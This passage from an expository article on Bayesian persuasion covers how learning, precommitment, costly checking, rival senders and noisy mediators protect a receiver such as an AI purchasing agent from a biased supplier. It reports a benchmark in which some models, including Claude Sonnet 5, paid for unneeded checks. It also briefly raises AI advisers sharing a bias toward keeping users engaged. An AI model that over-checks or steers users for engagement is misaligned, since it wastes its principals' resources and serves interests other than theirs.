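The proof groups the rounds by both the message and the action the receiver took. The frequencies of the states within each group serve as a posterior. Since every round's state comes from the same prior, these posteriors average to the prior in expectation, so a single fixed scheme with one message per group could have produced them. Low swap regret means the receiver's actions were, on average, nearly optimal for these posteriors, so the whole history is equivalent to an approximate best response to one fixed scheme.

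The insured agent fails this test. No storm came in the 90 weeks when it received "red" and bought cover, so buying cover was far from the best action. Grouping the weeks by message alone would hide this mistake, because "red" came before 100 storms and 100 calm weeks.

The last step is to show that a sender gains little from a receiver that only approximately best responds. A small change to the fixed scheme can turn the receiver's nearly best actions into exactly best ones. This hardly changes the sender's payoff, and a sender facing exact best responses cannot beat the classical optimum. The resulting limit on the sender's excess is

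2B × (1 + 2/p₀) × (swap regret per round) / G

Here B is the largest absolute value of the sender's payoff, and p₀ is the prior probability of the least likely state. G is a margin such that each action beats all others by at least G at some belief. The formula applies once swap regret per round is below Gp₀/2.

For the purchasing agent, a direct calculation gives a much tighter limit than the general formula, which allows purchases in up to 40% + 22δ of encounters. Suppose 20% of components are sound, and the agent gains 1 from buying a sound component and loses 1 from buying a defective one. If its regret is at most δ per round, its average payoff can be at most δ below what it would get by always declining. Its defective purchases therefore exceed its sound ones by at most δ per round, so it buys in at most 40% + δ of encounters.

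The agent can do this calculation without knowing anything about the supplier. The agent that misjudged its supplier's error rates and bought after every "passed" lost an average of 0.06 per encounter, but a no-regret learner could not keep losing at that rate.

Learning also restores much of the power the sender loses without commitment. If the supplier uses the same scheme every time, the agent gradually learns how reliable its messages are. Lin and Chen show that the supplier can then get close to the classical optimum, although the same messages would be worthless cheap talk in a single encounter with a rational agent.

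As regret falls, the sender's guaranteed payoff approaches the optimum more slowly than the cap does, because the guarantee's shortfall can be proportional to the square root of regret per round. With δ = 0.01, the supplier can sell in at most 41% of encounters but can guarantee sales in no more than 28.4%. The guarantee is lower because the agent may randomly refuse purchases that would benefit it only slightly, which reduces the supplier's payoff far more than the agent's.

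### When small mistakes matter a lot

The theorem on approximate best response covers several kinds of imperfect receiver, including one whose posterior is slightly wrong and one that follows quantal response, choosing at random but favouring actions with higher expected payoffs. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) studies quantal response with two actions. A sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can use a scheme designed for a perfectly rational receiver and still get at least half of what it could earn by knowing how error-prone the receiver is, provided the scheme reveals each unfavourable state separately.

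The theorem assumes that no action is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions is always at least as good. The judge who was indifferent between life and death sentences violates this assumption, because the two are always equally good for her. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) gives a similar case, in which the sender's best payoff falls from 1/2 to zero if the receiver breaks ties against the sender.

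Small mistakes by the receiver can also benefit the sender greatly. Hartline gives a game in which a leader earns 1 when a follower takes an action that lowers the follower's payoff by only ε. The leader earns nothing from a follower that best responds, but a follower with swap regret of ε per round can take that action every time. Similarly, a purchasing agent that learns to avoid bad components might keep accepting a fee too small to affect its regret much, even if such fees add up to a large sum for a supplier with many customers.

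### Which learners a sender can exploit

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves a converse for ordinary two-player games. If a learning algorithm can have swap regret R over some sequence of rounds, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than the opponent could by committing to one strategy. A learner therefore needs low swap regret to be safe in every such game.

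A weaker learner can still be safe from exploitation in some games. An agent that can only buy or decline has two swaps to consider, and each gains exactly as much as always giving one response would, so its swap regret after any message is at most twice its regret. The insurer could exploit its customer because the customer had a third option. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, found that a rival bidder cannot exploit a mean-based learner if everyone knows what the item is worth to the learner, but sometimes can if that value is private.

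Private information also weakens the guarantee for no-swap-regret learners. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each piece of private information is not enough to protect the learner. They propose a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, which considers replacing whole plans that specify an action for each possible piece of private information. Low polytope swap regret is enough to protect the learner, and Rubinstein and Zhao prove that it is also necessary if no piece of private information is too rare. But the number of plans grows quickly. An agent with two actions and ten possible private test results has 1,024 plans.

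The purchasing agent with its own test is such a case. A supplier that knew about the test could sell in 30% of encounters under the best fixed scheme. It might sell more often to a learner with low ordinary swap regret, but still in no more than 40% + δ of encounters, because the comparison with always declining doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

When an operator runs several learners, an opponent can sometimes manipulate the group even if each learner has low swap regret, as Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*. Learners that coordinate their algorithms can prevent this without sharing random choices, but the method must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient method works in all games unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. Learners that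 share private randomness can avoid the problem by acting as one player.

### Rounds, feedback and memory

These guarantees can take a long time to become useful. With three actions and payoffs that span two units, as in the insurance example, Hartline's bounds guarantee regret of at most 0.05 per round after about 7,000 rounds with the same message. Guaranteeing the same limit on swap regret takes about 21,000 rounds. A learner may do much better in practice, but neither guarantee protects a receiver that makes one irreversible decision.

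The standard method runs a separate learner for each possible message, so the number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible messages. A supplier that writes freely may never send the same text twice, so the agent has to sort messages into a few categories, such as "claims a passed test". The cap still applies if the agent learns a response to each category, although sorting may lose useful details.

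The agent also needs feedback on outcomes. When it declines a component, it usually doesn't find out whether the component was sound. Some algorithms need only the payoff from the action taken, but they have to try every action occasionally, and they learn more slowly. Hartline's figures imply that it takes about 36,000 rounds to guarantee ordinary regret of 0.05 per round in the three-action case. The feedback must also come from somewhere other than the supplier, or the supplier can manipulate it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people matched their reliance on a language model's advice to its reliability when they learned the right answers, but showed no significant adjustment otherwise.

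A language model can use outcomes recorded earlier in the same conversation. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past interactions to identify the most reliable of several peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether seven models could also act well on such evidence. Each of its 324 scenarios involved three successive decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions optimally in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%. Some models responded to the evidence but bought too much protection. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, paid for a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price.

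Making three decisions under stated rules is much easier than handling thousands of encounters with a sender that adapts. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that pretrained models often behaved like no-regret learners but failed in some simple cases, and it proposed training models directly to reduce regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this idea to swap regret and proves that the training can produce a no-swap-regret algorithm, but only in a very small network. The insurer's trick could still work on a large model that achieved low ordinary regret.

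A model with fixed weights keeps nothing between conversations unless its operator stores it. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that learn by choosing among prompts with systems that can also change the model's parameters. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote database queries, choosing among prompts alone gave lower regret relative to the available options but more failures, because the better configurations weren't among those options. A system can therefore have low regret and still perform poorly if its options are poor.

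The operator of the purchasing agent could keep the learning outside the model. The model would sort each message into a category, and an ordinary program would record the outcomes and choose the action with a no-swap-regret algorithm. Copies of the agent could share this record, so the algorithm would get the rounds it needs much faster. If the record also combined all suppliers, the cap would apply to them as a group, and a newcomer with only defective components could exploit the trust that honest suppliers had earned. Keeping a separate record for each supplier would prevent this, but the agent would have to learn about each one from scratch.

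## Precommitment, checking and rival senders

Learning protects a receiver only after many encounters, but the receiver, or the operator that designs it, can weaken persuasion before the first message arrives.

### A stricter threshold than the stakes justify

A judge who considers both kinds of error equally bad could commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%, instead of 50%. In the earlier example, this reduces convictions from 60% to 33.3% of cases and raises correct verdicts from 70% to 96.7%. The investigation then provides 0.73 bits of information about guilt per case instead of 0.28.

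A judge who really thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would face the same investigation but, by her own standards, gain nothing from it. The judge who binds herself gains because her threshold is stricter than her interests require. That also makes her threshold hard to keep. If the evidence left her 60% sure of guilt, she would want to convict, and a prosecutor who expected her to give in would run the weaker investigation. The operator of a purchasing agent can avoid this problem by using an ordinary program that completes a purchase only when the agent's stated probability is at least 90%. The supplier can't change that threshold by persuasion, although it may still be able to inflate the probability the agent states.

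If the prosecutor can prove guilt beyond any doubt, the stricter threshold doesn't reduce the number of correct convictions, since he still incriminates every guilty defendant. Real evidence is usually weaker. Suppose the best available investigation incriminates 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. The prosecutor can make its results less informative but not more, so the judge can be at most 79.4% sure of guilt.

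| Judge's threshold | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 90% | 13% | 88% |
| 79% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | None | None | 70% |

The best threshold is just below the strongest belief that honest evidence can produce. A judge who sets it any higher ignores good evidence and acquits everyone. An operator therefore has to know how strong honest evidence can be. A single threshold for all suppliers will shut out honest suppliers whose tests are less accurate.

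### Costs the receiver imposes on itself

People often bind themselves by arranging to lose something if they give in. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) describes a regulator who publicly promises to end a tax break before she meets the lobbyists who want to keep it. Breaking the promise would damage her credibility, so the lobbyists have to bring her stronger evidence.

Their regulator is in the same position as the judge. If the judge loses κ whenever she convicts, her threshold rises to (1 + κ)/2, so a loss of 0.8 raises it to 90%. She then reaches the right verdict in 96.7% of cases, but she loses 0.8 in the third of cases where she convicts. This lowers her average payoff by 0.267 to 0.70, the same as before. The same happens with any fixed loss, because the prosecutor always leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after counting the loss.

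A random cost of convicting can help the judge. Suppose the cost is 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, and the prosecutor must choose his investigation before anyone knows which it is. If he aims to make her 50% sure of guilt, he can incriminate 60% of defendants, but she convicts them only half the time. If he reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty, whatever the cost. Both plans give him a 30% conviction rate, and Tsakas and colleagues assume that he then chooses the one she prefers, which is to reveal the truth. He would strictly prefer that plan if the cost were slightly smaller and slightly more likely. With the original cost, the judge is always right and incurs the cost in 15% of cases, so her payoff is 0.85.

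The best random cost is zero half the time and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives her 0.925. Under this rule, her chance of convicting after an incriminating result equals her belief in guilt, which is the highest chance at which the prosecutor is still willing to reveal everything. In the regulator's case, the uncertainty could come from a legal opinion that she requests before the lobbyists commission their study and receives afterwards.

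An operator can get the same effect without the cost by having a program draw the threshold at random. With this distribution, the purchasing agent would reject 10% of the components that are 90% likely to be sound given honest but imperfect evidence, compared with 20% under the earlier even draw between 50% and 100%.

### Limits on how often the receiver may act

A professor who praises two students equally may admit which is stronger after learning that the hiring committee can interview only one of them. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* uses a similar story to examine whether a receiver gains from a limit on how often it can take the sender's preferred action.

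Suppose the judge may convict at most 40% of defendants. If the prosecutor still incriminated 60%, the judge would have to acquit a third of them at random, including some of the guilty. A prosecutor who cares only about the number of convictions gets 40% whether he incriminates 60% of defendants or 40%. But if he even slightly prefers convicting the guilty, he will incriminate all the guilty defendants and only one in seven innocent ones, and the judge will decide 90% of cases correctly.

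The paper proves that a tighter limit never hurts the receiver if there are two states and two actions, the receiver wants to match its action to the state, and the sender, for any given action, prefers the state that matches it. The limit must also be loose enough to allow the right action in every case. The theorem assumes that when several schemes are equally good for the sender, the sender uses the one that is best for the receiver.

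The effect of a purchase limit depends on the sender's preferences. Suppose a quarter of components are sound, the agent buys a component if it is at least 50% likely to be sound, and the supplier is especially keen to get rid of defective stock. Without a limit, the supplier passes every sound component and a third of the defective ones. If the agent may buy only a quarter of all components, the supplier passes half of the sound ones and a sixth of the defective ones. Half of the agent's purchases are still defective. It buys fewer defective components than before but now misses half of the sound ones, so it makes the same number of mistakes.

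With three states, a limit can hurt the receiver even if the sender's preferences match in this way. In the paper's example, a sender facing no limit lumps the first two states together to get its favourite action and reveals the third. When the receiver may take that action only half the time, the sender has some cases of the second state left over, which it uses to disguise the third. The receiver's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.83.

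To set a suitable limit on purchases, the operator must also know what share of components are sound. If 60% of a supplier's components are sound and the agent may buy only 40% of all its components, the agent must reject at least a third of the sound ones, however strong the evidence for them.

### The threat of checking

Suppose the purchasing agent can run its own perfect test at a cost of 0.1. It gains 1 from buying a sound component and loses 1 from buying a defective one. If it believes a component is sound with probability μ and buys without testing, it expects 2μ − 1. If it tests first and buys only if the component is sound, it expects μ − 0.1. The agent therefore tests when μ is between 10% and 90%, because declining is better below that range and buying without testing is better above it.

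If the supplier leaves the agent's belief in that range, the agent checks, and the supplier sells only sound components. The supplier does better by moving the belief to either zero or 90%, where the agent doesn't check. The table shows how the price of the test affects an agent with a prior of 20%.

| Price of the test | Belief the supplier aims for | Purchases | Defective components bought | Agent's average gain |
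|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 28.6% | 10.7% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 22.2% | 2.8% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 20.2% | 0.25% | 0.20 |

The agent never pays for a test in these cases. At a price of 0.1, it gains more than the 0.10 it would get by ignoring the supplier and testing everything.

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that if the receiver can acquire any kind of information at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes, the sender can always limit itself to inducing beliefs at which the receiver won't check. The sender can put whatever the receiver would have found out into its own message for free, so the receiver ends up with the same beliefs and has no reason to look further. If uncertainty is measured by entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and each nat costs λ, the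 agent buys without checking once its odds reach e^(1/λ). This threshold is a probability of 73% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 0.46.

Their theorem can fail if the only test available has a fixed fee and a fixed error rate. The sender may then do best by letting the receiver run the test. Matysková and Montes cite work by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier in which such a receiver would sometimes prefer a worse test.

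Checking wastes less good evidence than a strict threshold does. If an honest supplier can raise the agent's belief only to 80%, a fixed threshold of 90% rejects the component, while an agent that can check pays 0.1 to find out whether the component is good. But the threat of checking must stay credible. If a testing budget goes unused for a year, the operator may cut it, and the supplier can then return to aiming for a belief of 50%. The agent must also act on what it finds, and the models that adopted answers they had themselves rejected often failed to do so.

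### When cheaper checking hurts

The sender never gains when checking becomes easier. With two states and two actions, the receiver never loses from this change, provided the sender gains from persuasion however easy or hard checking is and a technical condition rules out ties. With more than two actions, the receiver can lose.

One of Matysková and Montes's examples can be told as a story about an investor and an adviser. A market is equally likely to rise or fall, and the investor can take a position of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Her ideal position is 2 if the market rises and −2 if it falls, while the adviser's ideal positions for her are 1 and −1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the position she takes and that side's ideal.

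If the investor can't check anything, the adviser leaves her 87.5% sure of the market's direction, the most he can tell her without prompting her to take the larger position. Her average loss is 2. If she can buy information at 15 per nat and is 87.5% sure, she will buy some and perhaps take the larger position. The adviser therefore tells her less, leaving her 84.4% sure, and her average loss rises to 2.25. He tells her everything only when information is cheap enough that she would never settle for the smaller position.

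*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that better outside information can also leave a receiver worse off when senders have to pay to disclose verifiable evidence, because the senders may respond by disclosing less.

Reading the sender's message may also take effort. The judge gains nothing on average from the prosecutor's best investigation, so she wouldn't read the report if it took even a little effort. Suppose she will read it only if it raises her share of correct verdicts by at least 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80%. The prosecutor can then incriminate only two in seven innocent defendants, and he convicts 50% of defendants overall. The judge's extra accuracy exactly offsets her effort. Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, considers senders who don't know how much effort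 attention takes the receiver. When such a sender reveals bad news precisely and lumps all good news together, it reveals more if attention takes a little effort than if it takes none.

### Rivals that can each reveal more

A second sender may reveal what the first one hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) give a condition under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Whatever the others do, each sender must be able to bring about on its own any more informative outcome that the group could have produced.

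This is enough because each sender, acting alone, could bring about any outcome more informative than a competitive equilibrium, and in equilibrium none of them wants to. Each is therefore at least as well off in the equilibrium, so colluding senders have no reason to choose a more informative outcome unless they are all exactly indifferent. The result still allows an equilibrium that reveals different facts from the collusive outcome, with neither more informative overall.

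In a trial where both lawyers can order any further investigation, competition between them reveals whether the defendant is guilty, because one of them can gain from another test whenever the judge is uncertain. If she is at least 50% sure of guilt but not certain, the defence can order a test that either proves guilt or leaves her just below 50%. If she is below 50% but not sure of innocence, the prosecutor can order a test that either proves innocence or brings her to 50%.

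The conclusion depends heavily on what each sender can do. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) report that Li and Norman found counterexamples to one of these results when any of its assumptions fails. Gradwohl and colleagues also give an example in which a receiver does better by listening to only one of two experts.

In the example, a policy is equally likely to be good or harmful, and two experts know which. Each expert is independently unbiased with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise always wants the policy adopted. If the policymaker hears both, there is an equilibrium in which every biased expert recommends the policy even if it is harmful. The policymaker is then right only 51% of the time.

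Now suppose the experts publish their signalling schemes and the policymaker picks one expert to consult. In every equilibrium, the policymaker learns the truth. If the chosen expert's scheme were not fully informative, the other expert could copy it and correct some of its mistakes in cases where this second expert was unbiased. The policymaker would switch to the second expert, and both would gain.

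If both experts are certainly biased, this argument fails, and they can both recommend the policy every time. Even at 1%, an expert who abandons the uninformative arrangement to become the one the policymaker consults gains only about half a percentage point. Two suppliers that met often might well profit more by keeping the arrangement. A policymaker who consults only one expert also loses any information that only the other has.

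### Advisers with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can talk to several AI models, none of which shares her goals. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model converses, for example by deploying fixed weights, and the user knows these rules. The central condition is that some weighted average of the models' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action and state, which means her payoff function lies near the convex hull of theirs, up to a constant.

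Suppose also that any one model would give the user everything she needs to choose her best action if it adopted the most helpful rule. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium her payoff is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching to the helpful rule. The switch leads to the same outcome whichever model makes it, so the weighted average of the models' payoffs can't rise either. Apart from the constant, that average differs from the user's payoff by at most ε at each outcome, so the switch would raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

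They give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by rival drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average payoff is then the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The condition holds exactly, so ε is zero and the doctor loses nothing.

If the doctor can also prescribe no drug, the two models share a bias towards prescribing. Their average payoff exceeds the patient's benefit by 0.15 when the doctor prescribes a drug and equals it otherwise. With the best constant, ε is 0.075, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.15. Adding more drug companies wouldn't remove this bias, because all their models would get a higher payoff from some prescription than from none.

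The guarantee disappears when the senders share a complete bias. Suppose two prosecutors both want a conviction whatever the truth. One runs the usual investigation and the other stays silent. Convictions are already at the 60% limit, so neither prosecutor can gain by changing strategy, and the judge is right 70% of the time, as with one prosecutor. Both revealing everything is also an equilibrium, because neither can then hide anything alone, but they won't necessarily reach it.

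The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer who care only about winning don't meet it, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty. They still reveal everything if each can order any further investigation.

Two assumptions limit the theorem's use to a purchasing agent. It assumes that all the models have the same information, so it doesn't cover a flaw that only one supplier knows about. It also assumes that the user can work out her best response to all of the models' rules, and Collina and colleagues cite a proof by Hossain and others that this problem can be computationally hard.

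They also consider a simpler user, who honestly reports how good each action looks and then chooses at random, favouring the better ones. Suppose she has three actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and choosing at random loses her at most 0.055. If the helpful rule would let her estimate each action's value to within 0.001, their bound limits her further loss to about 0.083, but if the error is 0.01, the bound guarantees nothing.

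To test whether real models surround a user's preferences, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for a human, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for misaligned AIs. A weighted average of the rewordings' judgments matched the original much better than any single rewording did. This test favoured averaging, because rewordings of one prompt have no strong reason to err in the same direction. In a harder test against real survey answers, averages of models' opinions also matched individual people better than any single model did. Neither experiment shows that models from competing companies lack a common bias, such as a preference for keeping users engaged.

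Kartik and colleagues show that if disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, adding senders can reduce what the receiver learns and leave it worse off, because senders may rely on each other to disclose.

### Mediators that add noise

An operator could also place a mediator between the supplier and the agent to pass on a garbled version of each report. Kosenko has studied mediators of this kind. Garbling destroys information, so it can help the receiver only by changing what the sender chooses to report.

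Simple noise doesn't make the judge more accurate. If a mediator reverses 10% of the prosecutor's reports at random, the prosecutor adjusts his investigation so that an incriminating report still leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt. Convictions fall from 60% to 54%, but the judge is still right only 70% of the time.

A better design makes the sender risk losing something. Suppose the mediator labels half of all incriminating reports "strong" and the other half "weak". It labels three in fourteen exonerating reports "weak" and the rest "clear". If the prosecutor investigates honestly, the judge sees the following.

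| Message | Share of cases | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15% | 100% | Convict |
| Weak | 30% | 50% | Convict |
| Clear | 55% | 0% | Acquit |

The prosecutor gets 45% of defendants convicted. If he incriminated even a few innocent people, the judge's belief after "weak" would fall below 50%, and he would lose those convictions. "Strong" reports alone would then give him at most 30%, so he stays honest. The judge is right 85% of the time instead of 70%, and she never has to follow a rule she would want to break.

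If the prosecutor would have told the truth anyway, the same mediator lowers the judge's accuracy from 100% to 85%. The operator also has to fit the noise to the prior and the threshold. If only 25% of defendants were guilty, even an honest investigation would leave the judge less than 50% sure of guilt after hearing "weak", so she would acquit half of the guilty defendants.
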